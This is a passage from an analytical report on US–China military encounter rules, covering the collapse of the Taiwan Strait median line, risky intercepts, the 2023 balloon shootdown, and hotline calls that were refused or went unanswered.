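Some of these objections have weakened with time. Doshi (2020), writing for the Brookings Institution, argues that China's armed forces had become a peer competitor and now met American forces well beyond Asia, so both sides had similar reasons to want safe encounters there. The 2014 negotiations also count against Pedrozo's fear of concessions, because the Americans got an agreement on encounters while telling China that surveillance would continue. His complaint that China already violates the collision regulations weakens his own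 argument about them. He could reply that China would violate a new agreement too, but the collision regulations provide no regular meeting like INCSEA's where the two navies could raise violations.

The objection about trawlers remains strong, but it is as much a reason for a broader agreement as for no agreement. The legal objection is only partly right, because an agreement could make encounters safer without settling whether surveillance was lawful. Still, China would have less reason than Washington to make surveillance operations comfortable. A Chinese analyst told the International Crisis Group, "Don't come, and then it will be safe." Redden and Saunders argue in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* that China's harassment was meant to raise the costs and risks of American surveillance. If that is right, Chinese commanders had a reason to keep some encounters dangerous whatever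 their government signed.

Chan reports in *Would a Cold War-style agreement help prevent China-US tensions from escalating?* that a retired PLA senior colonel later proposed an agreement modelled on INCSEA, but that a former American defence official was sceptical.

### The drone, the *Decatur* and the incident counts

The first serious test after the air annex came on 15 December 2016. The *Bowditch*, the survey ship that a Chinese frigate had turned away in 2001, was recovering underwater drones about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese navy ship that had been following it launched a small boat and took one of the drones. The Pentagon said the drone was collecting oceanographic data and that the Chinese crew ignored radio requests to return it. China's defence ministry said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships. It also demanded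 an end to American surveys in what it called Chinese waters. China returned the drone on 20 December.

The Chinese explanation is hard to believe, since the *Bowditch* was nearby and had asked for its equipment back. The two ships were in radio contact, as the rules encouraged, but this did not stop the seizure. Rules about safe distances and manoeuvres were of little use when the dispute was over the survey itself. The two governments still settled the matter within a week.

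The more dangerous encounter took place in September 2018 near Gaven Reef, which China had built up in the Spratly Islands. The destroyer USS *Decatur* sailed within 12 nautical miles of the reef on a freedom of navigation operation, meant to challenge a maritime claim that Washington considers excessive. A Chinese warship approached the *Decatur* to push it away. According to the American account, the ships came within 41 metres of each other and the *Decatur* turned to avoid a collision. China's defence ministry said that its ship had identified the American destroyer and warned it to leave.

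Experts in both countries agree that the 2014 rules do not apply in territorial seas. China claims a territorial sea in parts of the Spratlys where the United States does not recognise one, so the two navies could not agree on whether the rules applied there. Washington and Moscow had settled a similar dispute with their joint statement of 1989, but Washington and Beijing have issued no such statement. The Washington research institute CNAS (2019) reports that one Chinese senior colonel suggested ramming American ships that enter these waters.

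Figures for the period are too sparse to show how well the rules worked. In 2018 the US Pacific Fleet reported 18 "unsafe and/or unprofessional" encounters with Chinese forces since 2016, and officials said at least three involved fighter intercepts of surveillance planes. The total depends on American judgements of Chinese conduct. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the fleet, told the International Crisis Group that a close, fast intercept could be safe with an experienced pilot and unsafe with a novice. American officials could also call an encounter unsafe for political reasons, such as appearing tough on China.

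Nobody can calculate how often encounters went wrong without knowing the total number of encounters. There is also no comparable count from before 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Maritime Territorial and Exclusive Economic Zone (EEZ) Disputes Involving China* (2016) lists incidents in 2001, 2002, 2009, 2013 and 2014, but Pedrozo says many others never reached the press. The Pentagon's count of intercepts from 2021 to 2023 covers only aircraft, so comparing it with the 18 encounters cannot show a trend.

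The record shows that no American and Chinese military aircraft or ships collided between 2001 and 2018. Some experts credit the agreements with making encounters more professional. They may have helped, but the improvement began before the 2014 rules. Pedrozo, a critic of the PLA, wrote in 2012 that its pilots were intercepting American planes much more safely than in 2001 and that its warships were confronting American ships less often.

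## The Taiwan Strait median line, a tacit rule that stopped being kept

For decades, Chinese and Taiwanese military aircraft kept to their own sides of the median line, an unmarked line down the middle of the Taiwan Strait, although no agreement required it. The rule was between Beijing and Taipei and never applied to American ships and aircraft. But an American general drew the line, Washington urged both sides to respect it, and the PLA abandoned it after an American politician visited Taipei. It is the best-documented case since 1995 of a tacit rule that failed after lasting for decades.

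### Origins and uses of the line

Pacific Forum (2024), a research institute in Honolulu, traces the median line to the December 1954 treaty in which the United States promised to defend Taiwan. Other accounts date it to 1955 and credit Benjamin O. Davis Jr., an American air force general based in Taipei. Neither Chinese government signed an agreement on the line. According to Taiwan Today, a publication of Taiwan's foreign ministry, the two sides seem to have reached a tacit agreement only after air battles in 1958, when each cut back its flights into the other's airspace.

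*Breaking the Barrier* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) states that no PLA aircraft crossed the line between 1955 and 1999. This is hard to reconcile with the air battles of 1958, but crossings were evidently rare for most of that time.

The line had no legal force, and Beijing never recognised it. *China's navy begins to erase imaginary Taiwan Strait median line*, an analysis carried by the Inquirer, notes that Western warships sail through the strait to show that it is an international waterway but do nothing to enforce the line.

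The arrangement suited all three governments for different reasons. It gave Taiwan warning time. Where the strait is narrowest, the line is about 40 kilometres from Taiwan's territorial waters, which a fighter can cross in a few minutes. It also gave China some protection, because it kept Taiwan's American-equipped air force, which was the better of the two for decades, away from the mainland coast. Washington had promised to defend Taiwan and did not want either side to start a war that the United States would have to join.

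### Early crossings, 1999 to 2020

PLA aircraft crossed the median line in 1999, after Lee Teng-hui's "special state-to-state" remark. They rarely did so again until 31 March 2019, when two Chinese fighters flew across and Taiwan's government protested that the crossing was deliberate. Chinese aircraft crossed again in 2020, around the time of visits to Taipei by the American health secretary, Alex Azar, in August and an under secretary of state, Keith Krach, in September. On 7 October, Taiwan's defence minister said that Chinese aircraft had crossed the line 49 times that year, the most in any year since 1990, according to Focus Taiwan's *Chinese warplanes make most median line crossings in 30 years* (2020).

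These crossings worked as warnings because the PLA normally stayed on its own side. If its aircraft had crossed every week, nobody would have connected a particular flight with Azar's or Krach's visit.

In September 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that there was no median line, because Taiwan was part of China. But Chinese officials had sometimes talked as if the line existed. Wang Yi, the foreign minister in 2020, had earlier headed Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, and in that post he asked Taipei to open the line to civilian flights to relieve congestion. Taiwan Today quotes him as saying that "doing away with the line is the best way" to meet demand.

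The Global Taiwan Institute's *The Principle of Estoppel and Beijing's Sovereignty Claims over the Taiwan Strait* (2022) invokes estoppel, the legal principle that a state may not go back on a position others have relied on. This argument is difficult to win for the median line because Beijing had respected the line without ever saying it accepted it.

For nearly two years after the denial, the PLA still mostly kept to its side of the median line. Shattuck (2022), in *The PLA Air Force Erases the Taiwan Strait Centerline*, writes that Chinese military aircraft crossed it only a few times between September 2020 and August 2022. During this period, the PLA sent growing numbers of aircraft into the southwestern corner of Taiwan's air defence identification zone, near the Taiwanese-held island of Pratas and far from Taiwan itself. Taiwan's forces try to identify every aircraft in this zone, which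 is much larger than Taiwan's territorial airspace.

### Pelosi's visit and the exercises of August 2022

In July 2022 the press reported that Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, planned to visit Taiwan. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Hello?* (2022), the White House would have preferred her to delay but left the decision to her. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman promised "firm and forceful measures" if she went. President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping spoke by phone on 28 July, so unlike in 1999 and 2001, the two countries' leaders had talked before the crisis began. The call did not change either side's plans. Pelosi landed in Taipei on the evening of 2 August and left the next day.

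The PLA then held live-fire exercises in seven zones around Taiwan, on a much larger scale than those of 1995–96. Four of its missiles flew over the main island, which none had done in the earlier crisis. CSIS's *2022 in ADIZ Violations* records 446 PLA aircraft in the air defence zone that August, 302 of which crossed the median line. Chinese warships also went up to the line. At a panel discussion on 22 August, twelve days after the exercises ended, the journalist Kathrin Hille said that the remaining warships were still playing "cat and mouse" with Taiwan's navy there, according to Airforce Technology's *US considers the next move while Taiwan plays cat and mouse*.

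On 5 August China's foreign ministry announced eight measures against the United States. Three of them cancelled military contacts:

- talks between the two countries' theatre commanders, the officers in charge of forces in the region
- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks
- the meetings on safety at sea held under the MMCA

The other five suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. American officials told reporters that senior Chinese officers had not returned several calls that week from Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

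Answering those calls would probably not have stopped the exercises, which Chinese leaders had ordered and the PLA had announced in advance. The danger was an accident, because Chinese, Taiwanese and American forces were operating close to each other. After a collision, Austin and Milley would have been looking for someone in Beijing who would pick up the phone, as Ambassador Prueher was in 2001. Beijing also cancelled the MMCA meetings, where the two militaries regularly discussed unsafe encounters, just as such encounters became more likely. Most of these military talks did not resume until after late 2023.

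### What the ministry's figures count

Nearly all published figures on Chinese flights come from the daily reports that Taiwan's defence ministry began issuing in September 2020. These figures may cover aircraft detected anywhere around Taiwan, aircraft that entered the air defence zone, or aircraft that crossed the median line, and writers often mix them up. A yearly series from Taiwan's ruling party, published by the Taipei Times (2026), rises from 1,738 flights in 2022 to 4,734 in 2023. The 2022 number matches the count of aircraft that entered the zone, while the 2023 number seems to include every aircraft detected. Entries into the zone fell slightly in 2023.

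The table keeps the three counts apart. For 2026 it uses the monthly totals compiled by Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update*.

| Year | Entered the air defence zone | Detected around Taiwan | Crossed the median line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 380 | – | 49 by 7 October |
| 2021 | 972 | – | – |
| 2022 | 1,738 | – | 564 |
| 2023 | 1,703 | 4,734 | – |
| 2024 | 2,002 by 10 September | 5,107 | 686 in September and October |
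| 2025 | – | 5,709 | 529 in September and October |
| 2026 | – | 2,264 by 31 October | 282 in September and October |

The change in 2022 was sudden. CSIS counts 302 crossings in August and 261 from September to December, which leaves one for the first seven months of the year. It calculates that the year's total was more than 24 times the number of all known earlier crossings, which implies about 23 earlier ones. That is fewer than half the number the defence minister gave for 2020 alone, so CSIS was probably missing crossings from before the daily reports began.

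Other tallies also need care. The Jamestown Foundation's *Military Implications of PLA Aircraft Incursions in Taiwan's Airspace 2024* lists 240 days with crossings in 2021, a figure that cannot be reconciled with CSIS's and may include days when aircraft only entered the zone. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense, in *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025), gives 3,003 flights for the first nine months of 2025, but that includes both crossings of the line and flights into the southwestern and eastern airspace. The ministry also counts aircraft that cross an "extension" of the line beyond the strait itself. Its daily maps are only sketches, and according to Median Monitor, a website that digitises them, the marked areas can be about 60 kilometres from the actual activity. China publishes no figures that could be used to check these counts.

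Chinese flights fell by about half in 2026, and every month up to October had fewer than the same month of 2025, but this does not suggest that the PLA had gone back to respecting the line. In October, 59 per cent of the aircraft detected crossed it. On 20 July a Chinese military helicopter crossed, apparently for the first time, according to Focus Taiwan's *In apparent 1st, PLA chopper crosses Taiwan Strait median line* (2026). Connell reports that flights stopped on 14 and 15 May, when President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing, and were few around Xi's visit to Washington in September, but both times the PLA soon resumed them. On 3 November the defence ministry reported 49 aircraft, the most in a single day that year, with 31 across the line.

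Meanwhile, pressure at sea grew. *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low* (Zhang, 2026) describes a shift in Beijing's strategy from air missions to coastguard patrols. Connell counted 66 incursions by Chinese government vessels into waters around Taiwan and its outlying islands from January through October 2026.

### Two accounts of who broke the rule

Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said Beijing had destroyed a tacit agreement on military movements, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan Strait crossings have 'destroyed' tacit agreement on median line*. Before Pelosi's trip, the American government had argued that it would not change US policy, that an earlier Speaker, Newt Gingrich, had gone to Taiwan in 1997, and that Beijing should not use the visit as a pretext for military pressure.

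Beijing answers that Washington had first broken a more important understanding, its 1979 promise to keep relations with Taiwan unofficial. Pelosi was second in line to the presidency, and her visit followed those of Azar and Krach. The International Crisis Group's *Preventing War in the Taiwan Strait* (2023) partly supports this complaint. It finds that American support for Taipei had taken unprecedented forms and made the relationship more official, and that Beijing feared Washington was creating the conditions for permanent separation. It also describes how China's military operations were wearing down Taiwan's limited forces and adding to American fears of an invasion.

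The two accounts concern different rules. The record clearly shows that the PLA stopped keeping to the median line, and there is no sign that Taiwan's air force had begun crossing it first. It is much harder to decide whether Washington had already broken its promises on Taiwan's status, because the 1979 communiqué is vague about visits and Congress does not take orders from the president. *Avoiding the Abyss* (Swaine, 2024), a Quincy Institute paper, lists the perceived violation of a critical understanding on Taiwan among the likely triggers of a crisis. The word "perceived" matters because Chinese leaders could sincerely believe that Washington had broken its word while Americans just as sincerely denied it.

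There is good evidence both for and against the claim that Pelosi's visit was a pretext. Beijing had denied the line's existence two years earlier, and crossings continued long after a punishment for one visit would have ended, which suggests that Chinese leaders wanted the line gone and used the visit to end it. But the PLA had crossed it only once in the first seven months of 2022, so without the visit it might have kept to its side for longer. Most likely, Beijing already wanted to be rid of the rule, and the visit determined when and how abruptly it ended. The Strategist's *Beijing ditches median line as tensions rise in the Taiwan Strait* suggests another motive, that Beijing meant to push the tacit boundary gradually towards Taiwan, and notes that several explanations could be true at once.

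### Why the rule failed

The line had some of the qualities that help a tacit rule last, because both sides could find it on a map and radar showed when an aircraft crossed it. But the balance of forces that had made it worth keeping for China changed. Once the PLA had the stronger air force, it no longer needed the line to keep Taiwanese aircraft away, and the line mainly restricted China's own aircraft.

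Taiwan also became less able to deter crossings. By October 2020 its forces had spent more than NT$30 billion that year, 8.7 per cent of the defence budget, on monitoring and intercepting Chinese aircraft and ships, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. In March 2021 the air force stopped sending fighters to meet every Chinese flight and began tracking many of them with ground-based missile units. Flying across the line in retaliation would have risked a battle with a much larger air force, and President Tsai Ing-wen had promised not to provoke or escalate. Chiu said that Taiwan would respond if the PLA crossed its "red line", without saying where that was. Washington was unlikely to fight over a single crossing of an unofficial line, and repeated crossings came to seem more normal.

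The rule was unwritten, so Beijing could abandon it without withdrawing from an agreement. No text defined a violation, and no commission met to review complaints. The 2014 rules on encounters could not make up for this because they cover American and Chinese forces but not Taiwanese ones. Washington's assurances on Taiwan had a similar weakness. The word "unofficial" was written down, but each government could decide for itself what it allowed.

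A written agreement on the line was never a realistic alternative. By signing one with Taipei, Beijing would have come close to accepting a border between two states. Even a signed agreement would not have restored the military balance that had once made the line useful to China. It might have delayed the first routine crossings, because Chinese leaders would have had to admit they were breaking it, but the PLA would still have been strong enough to cross.

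## Risky intercepts, the 2023 balloon and the unanswered calls

In the autumn of 2021, almost a year before the PLA abandoned the median line, American commanders began to notice more dangerous Chinese intercepts over the East and South China Seas. Washington published its evidence in October 2023, after an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina and China's defence minister had refused to take a call about it.

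### The Pentagon's count of intercepts

On 17 October 2023 the Pentagon released photographs and videos of 15 Chinese intercepts. Ely Ratner, the assistant secretary of defence for the Indo-Pacific, told reporters that American forces had seen more than 180 such incidents since the autumn of 2021, more than in the previous decade. Including intercepts of allied aircraft, the total was nearly 300 (Garamone, *U.S. Accuses China of Conducting 'Centralized, Concerted' Campaign of Harassment of Aircraft*).

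The U.S. Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Releases Declassified Images, Videos* (2023) describes each of the 15 cases. On 24 May 2022, over the East China Sea, a Chinese fighter sped towards an American plane and crossed under its nose, so the crew lost sight of it. After the crew moved away, the fighter came back and flew 15 feet (5 metres) to the side of the plane and 10 feet (3 metres) below it. On 21 December 2022, over the South China Sea, another fighter flew in front of an American plane, within 20 feet (6 metres) of its nose, and the American pilot had to manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

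In 12 of the 15 cases the Chinese pilot came within 75 feet (23 metres), compared with the 500 feet (150 metres) in the American guidance of 2001. In June 2022 one pilot flew repeatedly above and below an American plane, displayed his weapons and answered a radio call with an expletive, despite the clause on uncivil language in the 2015 annex. In the most distant case, in July 2023, a fighter released eight flares 900 feet (270 metres) from an American aircraft.

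The Pentagon's term for all this was "coercive and risky". Radio Free Asia (2023) quotes its annual report on China's military, which lists examples from 2022:

- shining lasers at ships or aircraft
- reckless manoeuvres
- close approaches in the air or at sea
- closing in at high speed
- releasing flares, or chaff (material that confuses radar), near aircraft
- firing ballistic missiles over Taiwan

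The list sets no minimum distance or speed. Officials had more often called such encounters "unsafe and unprofessional", and Ratner declined to give the criteria that separate the two labels, according to Marine Corps Times. "Coercive" also describes a motive, which a video cannot show. An outsider with the same footage could not reproduce the count of 180.

Ratner said the intercepts were a centralised campaign to make American forces change how they operate. Their locations give his claim some support. The close intercepts before the EP-3 collision had appeared to come from a single unit on Hainan, but the 15 published cases include eight over the South China Sea and six over the East China Sea. The behaviour had spread well beyond one base, and senior commanders had either ordered it or let it continue.

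Much still depended on individual pilots. On the night of 24 October 2023, a week after the release, a Chinese fighter came within 10 feet (3 metres) of an American B-52 bomber over the South China Sea. Pacific Air Forces' *Unprofessional Intercept of US B-52 over South China Sea* expressed concern that the pilot did not know how close he had come to a collision. In the Global Times' *US 'unsafe interception' claim refuted* (2023), a Chinese military expert said that video of the intercept showed excellent flying skills. If the Americans were right, some Chinese pilots could not judge their distance, so an order to fly close would risk a collision even if nobody in Beijing wanted one.

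### Beijing's reply and the trouble with the figures

China's defence ministry answered on 20 October. According to the Global Times' *Ministry slams US fabrication of non-existent 'Chinese military threat'* (2023), its spokesman Zhang Xiaogang said American reconnaissance aircraft had carried out more than 2,000 "close-in activities" near China so far that year. He also said American warships had twice entered waters that China claims around the Paracel Islands and had passed through the Taiwan Strait five times. He described the Chinese response as professional and lawful, and called the United States "the real provocateur".

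Six days later the ministry released a video of its own. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported the ministry's claim that on 19 August the destroyer USS *Ralph Johnson* had crossed the bow of the Chinese warship *Guilin*, changed speed suddenly and come within 670 metres of Chinese ships. That distance is about sixteen times the gap in the 2018 *Decatur* encounter. The US Pacific Fleet told VOA that the Chinese had shown only cropped parts of a 90-minute encounter. The complaint was reasonable, but the Pentagon had also been selective, publishing 15 of its 180 cases.

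The two sides' figures on how often their aircraft meet are closer than their rhetoric. China's figure of 2,000 flights in less than ten months comes to about seven a day. The Washington Times (2023) reported that General Kenneth Wilsbach, head of American air forces in the Pacific, said in September that Chinese aircraft might intercept American ones ten times a day, and that American aircraft "do fly a lot close to China". He also said that most intercepts were safe. Even at an average of only three intercepts a day, the 180 cases would make up fewer than one in ten of the total over those two years.

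The claim of a sharp rise is harder to check because the Pentagon's release gives no yearly totals and no number of flights. More American flights, or fuller reporting by their crews, would have raised the count even if Chinese pilots flew no differently. The starting date is also uncertain. The South China Morning Post reported that American officials at a Washington forum in 2022 described a steep rise in unsafe intercepts that had begun about five years earlier, around 2017, though they may have been counting a different category.

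Chinese officials disputed who was to blame for the encounters more than how close the aircraft had come, and the footage is strong evidence that Chinese pilots repeatedly flew much too close. A rise in such encounters since 2021 is plausible because Aquilino and Ratner both described one, but estimates of its size depend entirely on American records that nobody outside the US government has checked.

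The two militaries might have examined the footage of the intercepts together at the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) talks, but ten of the 15 published cases happened after China cancelled those talks in August 2022. General Kenneth Wilsbach, then commander of US Pacific Air Forces, said Chinese officers were unwilling to discuss particular intercepts when the Americans complained about them.

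### The balloon, day by day

Relations had been improving slightly when the balloon arrived. Biden and Xi had met in November 2022 and agreed to resume some of the dialogues that China had broken off over Taiwan. Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, was due to fly to Beijing on 3 February 2023.

American officials reportedly tracked the balloon from its launch on China's southern coast, nearly a week before it reached Alaska. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *US Tracked Spy Balloon From China's Coast* (2023), which cites a CBS report, the balloon drifted towards Guam and Hawaii and then turned north.

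On Saturday 28 January, the balloon entered the American air defence identification zone north of the Aleutian Islands, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *The Chinese surveillance balloon traveled across Alaska* (2023). It then crossed Alaska. In a briefing reproduced in Erickson's *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (2023), VanHerck, who was responsible for the air defence of North America, explained why he let it pass. He had good reason to think it was a surveillance balloon, but it posed no physical threat and showed no hostile intent, so he could not act against it immediately.

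The balloon crossed into Canada on Monday 30 January. Officers at VanHerck's headquarters had taken it for another light probe of American defences, according to the Deccan Herald's *China's spy balloon drifted for 7 days across US*.

On Tuesday 31 January, the balloon unexpectedly re-entered the United States over Idaho. General Milley told Biden, who asked for military options, including shooting it down immediately.

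On Wednesday 1 February, the balloon was over Montana, where the air force keeps some of its nuclear missiles. Milley and Defence Secretary Austin advised against shooting it down over land because the debris could hurt people. Biden authorised the military to bring it down as soon as it could do so without undue risk to people below. American officials told Chinese officials several times that they might shoot, and Blinken told a Chinese diplomat in Washington that the United States had the right to protect its interests.

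**Thursday 2 February.** The news was now public. Republicans criticised Biden for not having acted, and some demanded that Blinken cancel his trip.

On Friday 3 February, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the balloon was a civilian airship for "mainly meteorological" research that westerly winds had blown far off course (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Unintended Entry*, 2023). China regretted the entry and attributed it to *force majeure*, the legal term for events beyond a party's control. Blinken postponed his trip hours before he was due to leave. An American official said Washington had noted China's regret but considered the balloon's presence a clear violation of sovereignty, according to the Washington Examiner's *Blinken postpones Beijing trip following Chinese spy balloon controversy* (2023). Blinken told Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, the same by phone.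 He also said he would go to Beijing when conditions allowed, VOA reported.

At 2:39 p.m. on Saturday 4 February, an F-22 fighter flying at 58,000 feet (17,700 metres) fired one missile into the balloon, which was slightly higher. Garamone reports in *F-22 Safely Shoots Down Chinese Spy Balloon Off South Carolina Coast* that the balloon came down about six miles offshore, in 47 feet (14 metres) of water. VanHerck said it was up to 200 feet (60 metres) tall and compared the size of its payload to that of a regional airliner.

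The next morning, Beijing time, China protested against the use of force. In *The Foreign Ministry Issues Statement on the US Claim* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it had repeatedly told Washington the airship was civilian and had asked for restraint. It also pointed out that the Pentagon's spokesman had said the balloon was no danger to people on the ground.

### What the balloon was doing

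The American account of the balloon's purpose is much better supported than the Chinese one. U-2 reconnaissance planes photographed the balloon in flight. On 9 February a State Department official said the images showed equipment that could intercept signals and was unlike a weather balloon's, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's defense minister snubs US counterpart over balloon shooting* (2023). The official also said the manufacturer had direct ties to the PLA. Washington claimed that similar balloons had flown over about 40 countries on five continents, although its spokesman did not name the countries.

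American officials were less alarmed about what the balloon had learned. VanHerck doubted it could collect much that China could not already get by other means. American forces covered or silenced sensitive sites along its path and studied the balloon in flight. In June 2023, after a preliminary analysis of the wreckage, officials said it had carried intelligence equipment but did not appear to have sent anything back to China, according to time.graphics' online chronology, *2023 Chinese balloon incident*. The officials may have meant that the American countermeasures worked, that the equipment failed or that its operators never switched it on. These possibilities suggest different Chinese intentions.

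It is also unclear whether China meant the balloon to cross the United States. VanHerck believed that its operators had planned the route and used its limited steering to catch suitable winds. But the balloon first drifted towards Guam and Hawaii, so it could have been on its way to spy on American bases in the Pacific when the winds carried it north. In that case, Beijing would have been lying only about the balloon's purpose, and not about the detour.

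In pleading *force majeure*, Beijing asked to be excused for an intrusion it said it could not prevent, as Washington had in 2001. The two governments still had no equivalent of the 1989 US–Soviet agreement on forces that strayed into the other's territory. Such an agreement might not have stopped Washington from shooting down the balloon, since it thought the flight was deliberate, but it would have required the two sides to discuss the intrusion as soon as they noticed it.

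Washington and Beijing also had no tacit rule about balloons. Washington and Moscow had knowingly tolerated each other's satellites, but VanHerck admitted that his command had failed to detect four earlier Chinese balloons that approached or crossed North America, and that it learned of them from intelligence agencies only afterwards. American silence about flights that nobody had noticed could not be consent, though the Chinese officers who ran the programme may have taken it as such.

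Kevin Chen, an analyst at the Singapore research institute RSIS, writes that Beijing did not answer American diplomats' first questions, then shared information slowly, and apparently did not think the balloon was a big issue. His argument that a quick call could have solved the problem is too optimistic. By Friday the two governments had exchanged several messages, and Blinken and Wang had spoken directly, but the two sides disagreed about what the balloon was. A convincing Chinese explanation on Tuesday, before the public knew, would have had a better chance of saving Blinken's trip. By Friday, Biden was under heavy pressure at home, and Blinken's cancellation removed the next chance for the two foreign ministries to meet.

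### Austin's call to Wei Fenghe

Immediately after the shootdown, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Austin and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. Pentagon spokesman Pat Ryder disclosed the refusal three days later, according to The Vibes' *China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing* (2023).

On 9 February China's defence ministry confirmed that it had rejected the US request for phone talks. Mo (2023), in *China rejects US call for phone talks*, quotes the spokesman, Senior Colonel Tan Kefei, as saying that the United States "did not create the due atmosphere" for talks between the two militaries. He called the shootdown irresponsible and seriously wrong.

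For once, the two governments agreed on the facts of a missed call. It did little practical harm, because the balloon was already in the sea, no American and Chinese forces were facing each other there, and Washington had warned Beijing beforehand that it might shoot. The refusal was more worrying as a sign of what might happen after the next collision in the air. On 7 February, three days after the shootdown, a Chinese fighter came within 20 feet (6 metres) of an American aircraft over the South China Sea. There is no evidence that this was retaliation, and another pilot had come just as close in December, but if the aircraft had collided that day, the two defence ministers would not have been on speaking terms. Lyle Morris, who had worked on China at the Pentagon until 2021, told the Associated Press that he feared another accident like the EP-3 collision in a far more hostile climate (Fortune,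 *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*).

### How a call is arranged

Under the Defense Telephone Link of 2008, one capital sends the other a request for a call or video conference between senior officials, and staff on both sides then arrange it over encrypted lines, according to Fortune. The agreement gives the receiving side 48 hours or more to respond. It allows officials to talk immediately but does not oblige them to talk at all, so Wei's refusal probably broke no written rule.

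David Sedney, who negotiated the hotline for the Pentagon, said that it took Washington decades to get China to accept one. Chinese staff then answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When a call was about anything sensitive, they would promise to check and call back when their leaders were ready, but then, he said, "Nothing would happen."

American officials and journalists often call all of these failures "unanswered" calls. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, for example, Austin's call "went unanswered", although the same article reports that Wei declined it. The word covers at least three different things:

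- **No one picked up.** Kristen Gunness was advising the head of the US Navy in March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*. She recalled that the Americans called and the phone "just rang". The two militaries talked about 24 hours later.
- **The other side declined.** Wei did this in 2023, and his ministry gave a reason.
- **The reply came days later.** Jiang took Clinton's call in 1999, five days after Clinton first tried to reach him.

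These failures need different remedies. Better staffing and regular tests could deal with a phone that nobody picks up. A shorter deadline could help with late replies, if leaders let their officials keep to it. Neither remedy would have put Austin through to Wei, because Wei's ministry had received the request, understood it and turned it down.

### Calls refused and taken, 2020 to 2021

Austin had failed to reach a senior Chinese officer before. In 2021 he tried three times to arrange talks with General Xu Qiliang, vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA. The South China Morning Post's *Unanswered phones, missed signals* reports that Chinese state media accused him of ignoring protocol, saying his counterpart was Defence Minister Wei. The objection had some basis, since Austin and Wei had equivalent titles. But Washington had a practical reason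 to prefer Xu, who ranked above Wei on the commission. Each government could therefore blame the other for the lack of contact.

The newspaper adds that the two countries' defence leaders held no talks between August 2020 and April 2022, but the Pentagon's October 2023 release mentions unspecified engagements between Austin and Wei in 2021. Admiral John Aquilino, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, said in October 2023 that he had been asking to speak to his Chinese counterparts for two and a half years and that they had not accepted any of his requests.

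On 30 October 2020, four days before the American presidential election, General Milley did get through to General Li Zuocheng, chief of the PLA's Joint Staff Department. He called Li again on 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol. Milley later told the Senate that he made both calls because intelligence reports suggested that the Chinese feared an American attack. He wanted to assure Li that none was coming. RSIS reports that the January call lasted more than an hour and attributes Li's willingness to take it largely to uncertainty in Beijing about American politics.

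These calls count against the view that Chinese officers never talk in a crisis, but the conditions were unusual. The crisis was inside the United States, China had no grievance to press, and Milley was offering information that Li badly wanted. The Chinese could also take the calls without appearing to excuse an American action. In 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023, by contrast, Beijing held that the Americans had done something wrong.

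The usual complaint about unanswered calls is also too broad, because Beijing kept talking to Washington through its diplomats during the balloon episode. Wang Yi spoke with Blinken even though China's defence minister refused to talk. Diplomats could pass on explanations and protests, but after a collision they would have been a slow way to tell ships and aircraft to keep apart.

The table lists the known calls and requests between 1999 and 2023. Most of the accounts are American, and officials seldom publicise a routine call that goes through, so the list probably makes contact look rarer than it was.

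| Date | Who called | Channel | What happened | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | Clinton to Jiang | Presidents' hotline | China declined to arrange a call; the two spoke later | Five days |
| April 2001 | Ambassador Prueher to the foreign ministry | Embassy telephone | Officials would not take his calls, then summoned him | About 12 hours |
| April 2001 | Washington to Jiang and his foreign and defence ministers | Telephone | None of them came to the phone, by one American account | Unknown |
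| March 2009 | US military to the PLA | Military telephone | Nobody picked up; the two sides talked later | About 24 hours |
| October 2020 | Milley to Li | Military call | Li took it | No known delay |
| January 2021 | Milley to Li | Military call | Li took it and they talked for over an hour | No known delay |
| 2021 | Austin to Xu, three times | Requests for talks | No talks took place | No reply known |
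| 2021 to 2023 | Aquilino to Chinese commanders | Requests for talks | China accepted none | Still waiting after two and a half years |
| July 2022 | Biden and Xi | Leaders' telephone call | They spoke before Pelosi's visit | No known delay |
| August 2022 | Austin and Milley to senior Chinese officers | Telephone | The officers did not return the calls | No reply that week |
| 3 February 2023 | Blinken to Wang | Diplomatic telephone call | Wang took it | No known delay |
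| 4 February 2023 | Austin to Wei | Defense Telephone Link | China declined | Public reason after five days |

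## Restored military channels and the first AI agreements, 2024 to 2026

Military contacts did not recover from the balloon episode until the two presidents intervened. In June 2023 China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, refused to meet Austin in Singapore, and Beijing cited the American sanctions on Li. On 15 November Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. They agreed to resume the military talks that China had cancelled after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and to start government talks on the risks of AI.

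### Calls and meetings after Woodside

The two militaries' most senior officers spoke by video on 21 December 2023. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks resumed in Washington in January 2024, and in April officers met in Hawaii under the MMCA, the maritime safety agreement. That month Austin held a video call with China's new defence minister, Dong Jun, whom he met in Singapore at the end of May. The theatre commanders were the last to talk, in September 2024, when Admiral Samuel Paparo, who had replaced Aquilino as head of US Indo-Pacific Command, spoke with General Wu Yanan, whose Southern Theatre Command covers the South China Sea.

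Staff had scheduled all these conversations for calm periods. The conversations gave officers on each side a chance to get to know their counterparts, but could not show whether anyone in Beijing would answer the phone after a collision.

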